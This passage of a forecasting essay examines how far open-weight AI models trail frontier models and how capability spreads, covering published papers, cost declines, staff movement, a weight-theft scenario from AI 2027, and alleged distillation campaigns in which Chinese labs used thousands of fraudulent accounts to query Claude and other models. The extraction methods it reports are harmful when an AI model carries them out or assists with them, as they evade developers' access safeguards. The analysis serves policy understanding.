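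Limiting the gap would also help followers if companies complied by releasing models sooner rather than by slowing internal work, because rivals could start learning from their products sooner. A cap might therefore shorten the open-weight lag it was meant to make visible. Disclosure would be nearly as useful for forecasting and wouldn't have this drawback.

### Evidence that would settle the size

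At a minimum, a company could publish three dates for every model it has released: when pretraining ended, when staff first used the model for ordinary work, and when customers could first buy it. The first two dates are of little use to a competitor by then. Anthropic has published the date its staff first used Mythos Preview for ordinary work.

Because a model can improve while its developer holds it back, companies would need to report more than dates. They would need to run the same benchmarks on saved versions of the model and report when one first passed the score of the version they eventually sold. The tests would have to cover AI research and hacking, with the public safeguards both on and off, because the Mythos case shows that the gap can be small in general but large in those fields. Open-weight developers would have to do the same, or the comparison would exaggerate the leader's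 advantage.

All of this would arrive after the fact. To measure the current gap, someone has to test the best internal models regularly while they are still secret and publish at least one number, such as how many months those models are ahead of the best model on sale. METR has already had the necessary access twice. Until someone publishes such a number, a forecaster can treat the public lag of four to six months as a floor for how far open-weight models trail the best internal models, and add two to four months for the time developers hold models before release.

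## How capability passes from the leader to its followers

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, estimates that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training, yet their models are only six to nine months behind (quoted in Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*). The followers probably don't keep up through their own spending alone. They can also read other developers' papers, build on released models, hire people who know how the leader works, train on the answers its products give, or wait until the same work costs less. A government can steal the model. Each channel would close for a different reason, and some don't lead to a model the public can download.

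### Papers and released weights

A published paper makes a method available to every laboratory on the day it appears. Released weights also give anyone who downloads them the benefit of the data and chips used to train the model. Kotasthane and colleagues describe a "shared artifacts" effect in which Chinese laboratories build on one another's public models, while closed American companies each pay for the same groundwork separately. Lee compares this to a study group in which nobody formally collaborates.

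Aschenbrenner forecast that open models would fall behind because the leading laboratories had decided to stop publishing. Followers can still learn from each other, though, because their own papers and models remain public. The American leaders also benefit from this openness, since they can read the same papers.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expects Chinese developers to keep sharing while they are well behind, because at about six months behind they are unlikely to discover anything that would help the Americans much, and they gain more from sharing with each other than they lose. In the scenario this changes in 2027, when China has stolen an American model and has something to protect. Apart from theft, then, the channel stays open as long as followers choose to publish, which depends mostly on their business and their government.

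### Finding the same idea independently

In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They point out that some insights give their owner an advantage for a few weeks and others for years. Much depends on whether outsiders can infer the idea from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but they give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

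OpenAI revealed that concept by selling o1, and could have kept it secret only by not releasing the product. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that the advantages of keeping models closed were temporary. DeepSeek's release of R1 about four months after o1 seemed to prove him right.

R1 is now a disputed example of rediscovery. In a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of extracting reasoning abilities from American models since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. If they are right, R1 was not purely a rediscovery. But distillation would better explain the strength of R1's base model or its later polishing than the reasoning of R1-Zero, which learned without worked solutions to imitate. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that appeared at about the same time, is a clearer example of rediscovery, because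 the agencies say Moonshot's alleged campaign began only in mid-2025.

### Waiting for the cost to fall

A smaller laboratory can also wait until it can afford what the leader did earlier. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, among language models tested from 2012 to 2023. If a training run costs C today and a laboratory can spend B, then

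months to wait = 8 × log₂(C ÷ B)

Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. With that cost halving every eight months, a laboratory with $100 million could afford the same training after eight months, one with $25 million after 24 months, and one with $10 million after almost three years.

Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold each year, counting both cheaper chips and better methods. At that rate costs halve every six months, which cuts the 24 months to 18. But the data behind the eight-month figure end in 2023, before reasoning models, and the figure covers only the computing for a training run, not the research before it. A laboratory also has to learn the better methods to benefit from them, so if the leaders discover most of them and keep them secret, costs fall more slowly for everyone else.

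These waits are much longer than the measured lag for all but the richest followers, because the calculation holds the follower's budget fixed. Real budgets grow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year while algorithms have improved about threefold, which together make a fifteenfold yearly increase in effective computing. Suppose a follower grows just as fast but always has a tenth of the leader's chips. It reaches the leader's level after

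12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 10 months

A follower with a quarter of the leader's chips takes about six months to catch up. For a tenfold difference, Amodei's figures gave a lag of about twenty months, but only if neither side's budget grows.

Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power, so the comparison with Lee's figures is rough. A company with less than a tenth of the leader's budget should be at least ten months behind, but Lee estimates that Chinese companies are six to nine months behind. Some other channel may explain the difference. The same arithmetic suggests that export controls have a limited effect, because cutting a follower from a quarter of the leader's chips to a tenth would add about four months to its lag.

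### What employees know

The most valuable algorithmic ideas take up very little space. Dean measures a company's secrecy by whether it can keep an attacker from getting 1 of the 10 most useful kilobytes it produced in the past month, which together are a few pages of text. Stealing a model's weights would mean moving about 2 terabytes a month. Dean calls the difference roughly a millionfold, but 2 terabytes is about two billion times 1 kilobyte.

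Dean estimates that in 2024 about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. A rival can therefore learn much by hiring one of them, without anyone copying a file. People also reveal ideas by accident, in conversation or at conferences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Ideas can also be stolen. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This evidence shows that companies are exposed, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many months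 any follower has gained.

Leaked ideas help a fast follower far more than they help a small group. Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights can use the model at once, but a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A company that has all three can apply the recipe to every model it builds afterwards.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, based mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the work they need. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, bans on remote work and even living quarters on site. The experts RAND consulted agreed that compartmentalisation was essential but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Compartmentalisation slows the leader's own work because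 AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

In *AI 2027*, automation makes secrecy easier because OpenBrain no longer needs most of its human researchers. Dean projects that the number of people with broad access falls from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 the following April and 100 by the end of 2027. He assumes that 20 of the 2,000 are passing information to China, and that one of those 20 remains until August 2027. Ten people at a security workshop estimated, on average, a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include a spy or someone under coercion, even after screening.

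### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* includes both leaks and a theft. Its *Research* page forecasts that companies will lose models through poor security and secrets through espionage. Dean adapts RAND's five security levels to forecast when this will happen. A company at a given level has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attacker of the corresponding class who tries to steal a frontier model within two months. Level 1 covers amateurs with up to $1,000, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders with up to $1 million, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about a thousand people.

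| Dean's forecast | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, security of weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, security of secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, AI R&D progress multiplier | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent, AI R&D progress multiplier | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

When China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, OpenBrain has level 3 security against a level 5 attacker. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security, but reaching level 5 takes about a year. The theft raises DeepCent's multiplier from 1.5 to 4, close to OpenBrain's 5, but by August it is less than half of OpenBrain's again. The stolen model narrows the gap for a few months, then becomes obsolete as OpenBrain builds better ones.

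Others share Dean's assumption that a state would try. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. The respondents probably worry about theft more than most people do, though they also know more about it.

China never releases the stolen model, because that would give it to every other country and company while China was trying to get ahead of them. The theft therefore changes the race between two states but gives nothing to terrorists or small businesses.

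One reader who commented on *AI 2027* before its release has since criticised the security forecast for ignoring distillation of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A rival with a good base model may need only what the leader's later training added, which can be much smaller than the whole model. He thought the omission made only a moderate difference, because by the time OpenBrain could protect its algorithmic secrets it could probably prevent this kind of copying too. But he guessed that China would also have taken the reinforcement-learning gains of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably a second full set of weights, since limits on how much data can leave a building protect less as models get smaller.

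How much this matters depends on where a model's value comes from. If most of it comes from a huge pretraining run, a rival has to repeat the run or steal the model. If most of it comes from reinforcement learning, copying those gains onto another base model could be nearly as good as stealing the model. The critic was unsure which source would contribute more.

### Distillation from a rival's products

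If the developer sells access to the model, a rival can distil those gains into its own model without hacking the developer. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of their terms of use.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It alleged that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which developers teach largely after pretraining. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as the reward in another model's reinforcement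 learning. This is close to what the critic of the *AI 2027* forecast had in mind.

Other companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Computer Weekly reports that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

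The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The six include the makers of GLM and Kimi, which anyone can download, so if the agencies are right, distillation is one of the main ways that open-weight models gain near-frontier ability.

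Distillation is also fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But followers can only distill models they can query, so they couldn't distill Mythos Preview while Anthropic limited it to its staff and a few partners. Distillation can therefore shorten the lag behind publicly available models, but not the time a laboratory holds a model back.

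### What the accused say, and what remains unproven

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. According to The Next Web, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

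Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied informally in July that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

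Xian's argument is strong against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but weaker against the advisory's narrower charge. Caixin Global reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are the last stages of training and can be quick. DeepSeek's two reinforcement-learning runs for R1 took less than 12 days in total. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3, though it may have withdrawn the model for part of that time.

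The experts Shen quotes objected that officials had shown no evidence, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Some indirect evidence is public, but it is inconclusive. Kotasthane and colleagues cite reports that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and that Kimi K2 behaves more like Claude Sonnet 4.5 on agent tasks than some Claude models behave like each other. However, a model can pick up a rival's name from text on the web. The first version of K2 also can't have copied Sonnet 4.5 in particular, because it came out earlier.

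The claim that these companies queried American models on a large scale is credible. Several American companies and three agencies make it, and Anthropic says it traced accounts through technical records to particular researchers. Anthropic describes those records but hasn't published them, so outsiders have to trust its account. Nobody has shown, however, that the querying explains much of the followers' progress. An Anthropic representative told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them. Kratsios conceded in an April memorandum that distilled copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

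The volume of data doesn't settle the question either. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but post-training uses far less data, and DeepSeek markedly changed R1's behaviour with a few thousand examples.

The timing of releases offers a little evidence in both directions. On 30 September OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had disrupted a campaign, first observed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It blamed Moonshot (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro just over three weeks later, and the model was only 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. Moonshot may have collected what it needed before OpenAI acted, so the next few Kimi models will be a better test. Amazon, which the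 agencies don't accuse, was about three months further behind with Ergo than Moonshot was. That fits the accusation, but Amazon differs from Moonshot in many other ways.

Both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which pressed for the investigation, compete with the free models. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it had trained partly by distillation.

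The American companies have little legal recourse against distillation. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that they lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines it. Their defences are mostly technical. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic, verifies some kinds of account more strictly and shares warnings with other companies. The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never know. Only withholding the model prevents distillation completely, but the company then gives up the revenue.

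Anthropic's hope of a 12-to-24-month American lead depends partly on how much distillation contributes. If distillation accounts for the missing few months in the arithmetic above, stopping it would put a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips about ten months behind, still short of a year. A longer lead would also require tighter chip controls, or a leader that keeps its best methods and models to itself.

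### Which channels end in public weights

A follower that publishes its models passes on the advances built into them, no matter how it learned of those advances. A state project that steals a model or an idea has little reason to publish its own models.

| Channel | What passes | How fast | What slows or closes it | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and released weights | Methods, or a whole model | At once | Followers stop publishing | Public weights |
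| Independent rediscovery | A method | About four months for o1's | The leader hides the product; security doesn't help | Public weights, if the finder publishes |
| Falling compute cost | The ability to repeat an old run | Eight months per halving | Secret methods, fewer chips | Public weights, often years later for small laboratories |
| Movement of staff | Know-how | As soon as someone changes jobs | Fewer people who know the whole recipe | A rival company, and public weights if it publishes |
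| Leaked ideas | A few pages of text | Within a month in *AI 2027* | Compartmentalisation | A rival state in *AI 2027*; public weights if a company that publishes gets them |
| Theft of weights | A whole model | Within about two months in *AI 2027* | State-level security | A rival state only |
| Distillation | Skills that show in a model's answers | Starts within a day of release | Detection, or withholding the model | Public weights, since the accused companies publish many of their models |

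## Whether developers will keep releasing their best models

A follower can learn everything the leader knows and still keep its model private. The open-weight lag of four to six months that researchers measured in 2026 therefore depends on perhaps a dozen companies choosing to release each new model they train. If they all stopped releasing models at the end of 2027, the best model available to download in late 2028 would be a year old.

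### Why companies give models away

Releasing a model's weights can bring a developer publicity and customers, even though competitors can then sell access to a model that cost $200 million. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek released R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, on the reasons. Li said that publishing a model makes its developer famous, and some of the people who hear about it then pay for the API. American customers also distrust Chinese servers ("people just don't accept your API"), so Z.AI had to release its models openly to enter that market.

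Chinese open models did attract users. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights by August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so these figures overstate how common open models are elsewhere.

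A company with a cloud business can earn money from users who never pay for the model. Alibaba gives away most of its Qwen models and rents out the servers that many developers run them on. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to September 2025, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for its cloud services. Amazon, which also has a cloud business, may have reasoned the same way about Ergo.

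Free models also hurt rivals that sell access. A free model that is good enough for most jobs, even if it is no better than Claude or GPT, forces the leaders to cut prices or lose customers, which leaves them less money for the next model. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, described this tactic in March 2024, before his company published its Kimi models. He thought that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" but that laggards might do it to stir things up. By August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, he called his motives a mix of conviction and strategy, and gave the example of a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2.

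Yang's first answer implies that a developer publishes because it is behind. By its founder's reasoning, Moonshot should stop publishing if it ever takes the lead. Open models could then stay close to the frontier for years without reaching it.

Analysts disagree most about how scarce computing power affects release decisions. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot ran out of capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing the weights solves this problem, because other companies can then serve the model on chips that Moonshot could never buy. Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions and API access.

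Kotasthane and colleagues reject a shortage of chips as the main reason companies publish their models. If it were, the companies with the fewest chips would be the most open, but Alibaba has the most computing power in China and publishes more than anyone, while several small start-ups first tried charging for closed models. Meta also published its Llama models despite having one of the world's largest stocks of chips. These examples show that companies can be open without a shortage, though a shortage could still be decisive for a company in Moonshot's position. Kotasthane and colleagues also don't account for ByteDance, a rich company that keeps its Doubao models closed.

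The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open releases. A ministry, bank or army that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off access. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Free models also earn goodwill abroad. In July 2026, Xi Jinping launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Provincial governments pay 20 to 50 percent of some companies' cloud costs for training, which makes it easier for those companies to give their models away.

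Some founders also believe in openness for its own sake. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect. Respect helps a company hire, so conviction and self-interest are hard to tell apart. But a founder who talks this way in public will find it embarrassing to stop releasing open models.

### What pushes the other way

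Training costs keep rising, and investors eventually want their money back. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices, and its output price went up between 2.3 and 4.6 times. Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price. Raising prices is awkward for DeepSeek because its customers can switch to another host that runs the same weights.

Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish Qwen's weights in full, while managers cared more about API income. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. As a compromise for now, Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only through its API.

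Misuse is another risk for developers, since they can't recall a model they have published. If courts or regulators ever make developers pay for damage that strangers do with their models, every published model will carry a liability of unknown size. Huang Li, a Chinese legal scholar, wants the government to list models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

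A senior engineer at Z.AI gave Cheung and Wang the opposite view. The engineer argued that the largest models need so much hardware that few people can run them at a scale that threatens China, and that the one country that could, the United States, already has better models. That may reassure Beijing, but it is less comforting to everyone else, because a criminal can rent a server and do harm without a national-scale deployment.

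Security reviews also delay releases, even when the answer is yes, as Z.AI's did with GLM-5.3.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Meta made the best-known promise. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", saying that Meta could release its models openly because its business did not depend on selling access to them. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Yang's rule that laggards publish doesn't explain this change, since Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring and Meta was falling behind. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Its wavering shows that a company may abandon its chief executive's public commitment when that commitment no longer suits it.

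OpenAI has moved partway toward open releases. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and two days later it released the stronger GPT-5 with closed weights. Google also publishes the weights of smaller models and sells access to its best ones. Open releases are a side product for both companies, so forecasters shouldn't expect them to track the frontier closely.

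The Chinese start-ups come much closer to publishing everything. Moonshot posted the weights of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. Moonshot then released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as well.

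GLM-5.3 took longer. Analysts were already writing about it on 21 August, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) dates the arrival of its weights to October, so Z.AI seems to have held them for something like two months. A delay of this kind adds directly to the lag:

lag of the weights = lag of the product + time the developer holds the weights

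Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after the first closed model of its level, and Moonshot released its weights 12 days later, 64 days behind the closed model. If Moonshot had waited six months to release the weights, they would have been nearly eight months behind. Even then, no company would have announced that it was closing its models, and many people would still describe Moonshot as an open developer.

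Two Western companies published large models late in the year. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Neither company led the field, so both fit Yang's description of who publishes.

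### Washington debates a ban

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced models unless those weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government now has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

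In July 2025 the White House went further and endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* quotes the passage, which attributes "geostrategic value" to open models because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan leaves each release "fundamentally up to the developer" and asks the government to create a supportive environment, for example by making it easier for universities and start-ups to buy computing power for short periods. It provides no money for an American competitor to DeepSeek. Interconnects thought that American companies published little because they gained little from it, and cheaper access to chips would not change that for the large laboratories.

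The launch of Kimi K3 tested this policy a year later. Within days, officials were again discussing how to keep American companies away from Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios, lists their options as security warnings, limits on government purchasing, and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to trade controlled technology. The Commerce Department had already considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025. Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that officials can't easily stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

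Mozilla's September edition records that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". In mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou instead described a mix of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. By November the administration was considering an even milder measure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies would have to disclose their use of Chinese models publicly, which would discourage that use without angering industry or Beijing.

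These measures could weaken a Chinese company's reasons for publishing its models, though they would not stop it from doing so. Z.AI opened its models partly to reach American customers who refused its API. If embarrassment or purchasing rules drove those customers away from the downloadable version too, Z.AI would lose that reason. The same measures would improve the market for Ergo and its successors. So American pressure is more likely to change who publishes the best open model than to end publication.

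### Beijing builds a gate and leaves it open

Beijing has more power over the outcome because it can give orders to the companies that make most of the leading open models. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment before release. Technology affecting national security would, in principle, stay closed or be opened only within strict limits. Cheung and Wang note that by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining this logic to the public.

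That July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in major companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that officials had raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

The rules the government proposed on 16 October were looser than those meetings suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. Xie and Huang (2026) reported the commerce ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The rules would ban the export of AI systems that write and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export systems that help find software vulnerabilities. A company that sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an API or an app would not count as exporting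 it, but one that installs the model on a foreign customer's machines would.

The ministry plans to license open releases automatically, more or less on request, and the controls don't cover technology that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

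Under the controls described in Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a model of any size trained on China's "core data" could not leave the country, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. The catalogue also sets thresholds, including 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The Biden administration's rules on testing before release also used the 10²⁶ figure, and US critics thought such thresholds nearly useless. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold by 40 percent. The models most important to this forecast are therefore the most likely to need a licence.

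So far, the interim rules have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing their models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek registered its models within days. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for recent models and for some it had yet to release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model of the year, less than three weeks after the announcement.

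The October draft is milder than Chen's tiers because it grants middle-tier licences automatically. But under the draft the government learns in advance what each company intends to publish, and it could stop granting the licences automatically without a new law. The draft also leaves a practical question about hacking, because a general model can write malware and find vulnerabilities without having been built to. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they were still waiting for clearer operating guidance.

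### When Chinese openness might end

Kotasthane and colleagues make the most explicit forecast. They think Beijing will find it rational to restrict open releases only after China crosses three thresholds, roughly in this order.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Why restriction becomes attractive | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic consolidation | Hundreds of developers shrink to five to eight large ones | Officials can coordinate five companies but not seven hundred | Under way |
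| Lock-in | Foreign businesses depend on Chinese clouds and can't easily switch | Companies can move captive users from free downloads to paid access | Early; 12 to 18 more months |
| Saturation | American companies have lost their pricing power, and others publish enough to keep prices low | Another Chinese release achieves little | Not reached; the hardest to date |

Putting these together, they expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, but not as a sudden ban. Companies might sell a model for six months before publishing its weights, or publish only smaller versions. They might also publish models that reason well but leave out the parts needed to use tools or see images. Friendly countries could get better terms.

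The first threshold is less of an obstacle than it appears from the table. Officials had consulted some of the largest developers by July, and the government can register every developer whether there are five or fifty. American chip controls also bring the threshold closer by raising the cost of training in China and driving weaker companies out of business.

The third threshold requires companies outside China to be publishing strong models already, so if Beijing waits for that, the world will lose relatively little when Chinese releases stop. Kotasthane and colleagues call the time others need to fill the gap the compensation delay, and think a delay of 12 to 18 months would give China real bargaining power. On Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. If Amazon keeps publishing at that distance, a Chinese withdrawal would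 lengthen the open-weight lag by about three months. That figure could grow later, since Western developers would also lose the Chinese papers and models they learn from.

Kotasthane and colleagues also point to solar panels, which China never stopped exporting even when it dominated the market, because its profits depended on selling them everywhere. The October draft complicates the comparison, because it also proposed controls on twelve solar technologies, nearly all of them methods of making panels and their materials. Beijing seems willing to export the panels while restricting the technology for making them. The AI equivalent would be to keep releasing weights while keeping chip designs and training methods in China, and the draft would restrict AI chip design and the fast links between chips.

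Their date depends on nothing dramatic happening first. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, warned that a serious incident with an open model could turn the public in both the United States and China against all open models. They want officials from the two countries to agree on standards before that happens, and they argue that open weights are a good place to start because each side can download and test the other's models without having to trust the other. The two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. A shared standard might keep open release going for longer, but it could just as well become the first joint limit on it.

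### Kokotajlo, Dickson and the signs to watch

Kokotajlo told Dickson that a public release of something like the early-2027 models in his scenario was "not at all guaranteed", given the obvious risks. Dickson thought that developers were strongly committed to release and that governments would be slow to stop them. The record since their exchange favours Dickson on both points. The US government chose not to ban anything despite the provocation of Kimi K3, and China's export controls allow open models. If restrictions came in late 2028, the date Kotasthane and colleagues give, most of Kokotajlo's 2028 window would already have passed.

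They may be talking about different things, however. Kokotajlo's doubt is reasonable for any particular laboratory, as Meta shows. Dickson only needs one laboratory to go ahead. If n developers have a model of a certain level and each publishes it with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six developers each have a 30 percent chance of releasing their best model and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. But companies under one government do not decide independently. If four of the six are Chinese and Beijing forbids release, two remain and the chance falls to 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single order from Beijing would matter more than several companies changing their minds, and why Mistral and Amazon deserve as much attention as Moonshot.

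The next sign will be the final wording of the Chinese catalogue, on which consultation closed on 15 November. If open release of restricted models keeps its automatic licence, Dickson's case gets stronger. If officials begin to assess such models one by one, Chen's middle tier will have arrived two years earlier than Kotasthane and colleagues expect. The delay between a model going on sale and its weights being released is easier to track and harder to disguise. It was eleven or twelve days for Moonshot and about two months for GLM-5.3. If it rose towards six months at several companies, the graduated restriction would have begun, even without an announcement.

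A harder test will come when an open developer trains a model that its own staff consider dangerous. GLM-5.3 came closest in 2026, and Z.AI published it after extra checks, but it still trailed that spring's closed models in hacking. No developer with a policy of publishing its weights has yet had to decide whether to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Open developers match closed models' hacking skills in roughly six or seven months, or somewhat longer after a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so one of them will probably face that decision in the first half of 2027. If Kokotajlo's argument is right, that developer will hold the weights back. If it publishes them anyway, that will be strong evidence against the idea that obvious risks are enough to stop a release.

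## What a lag of months means when AI speeds up AI research

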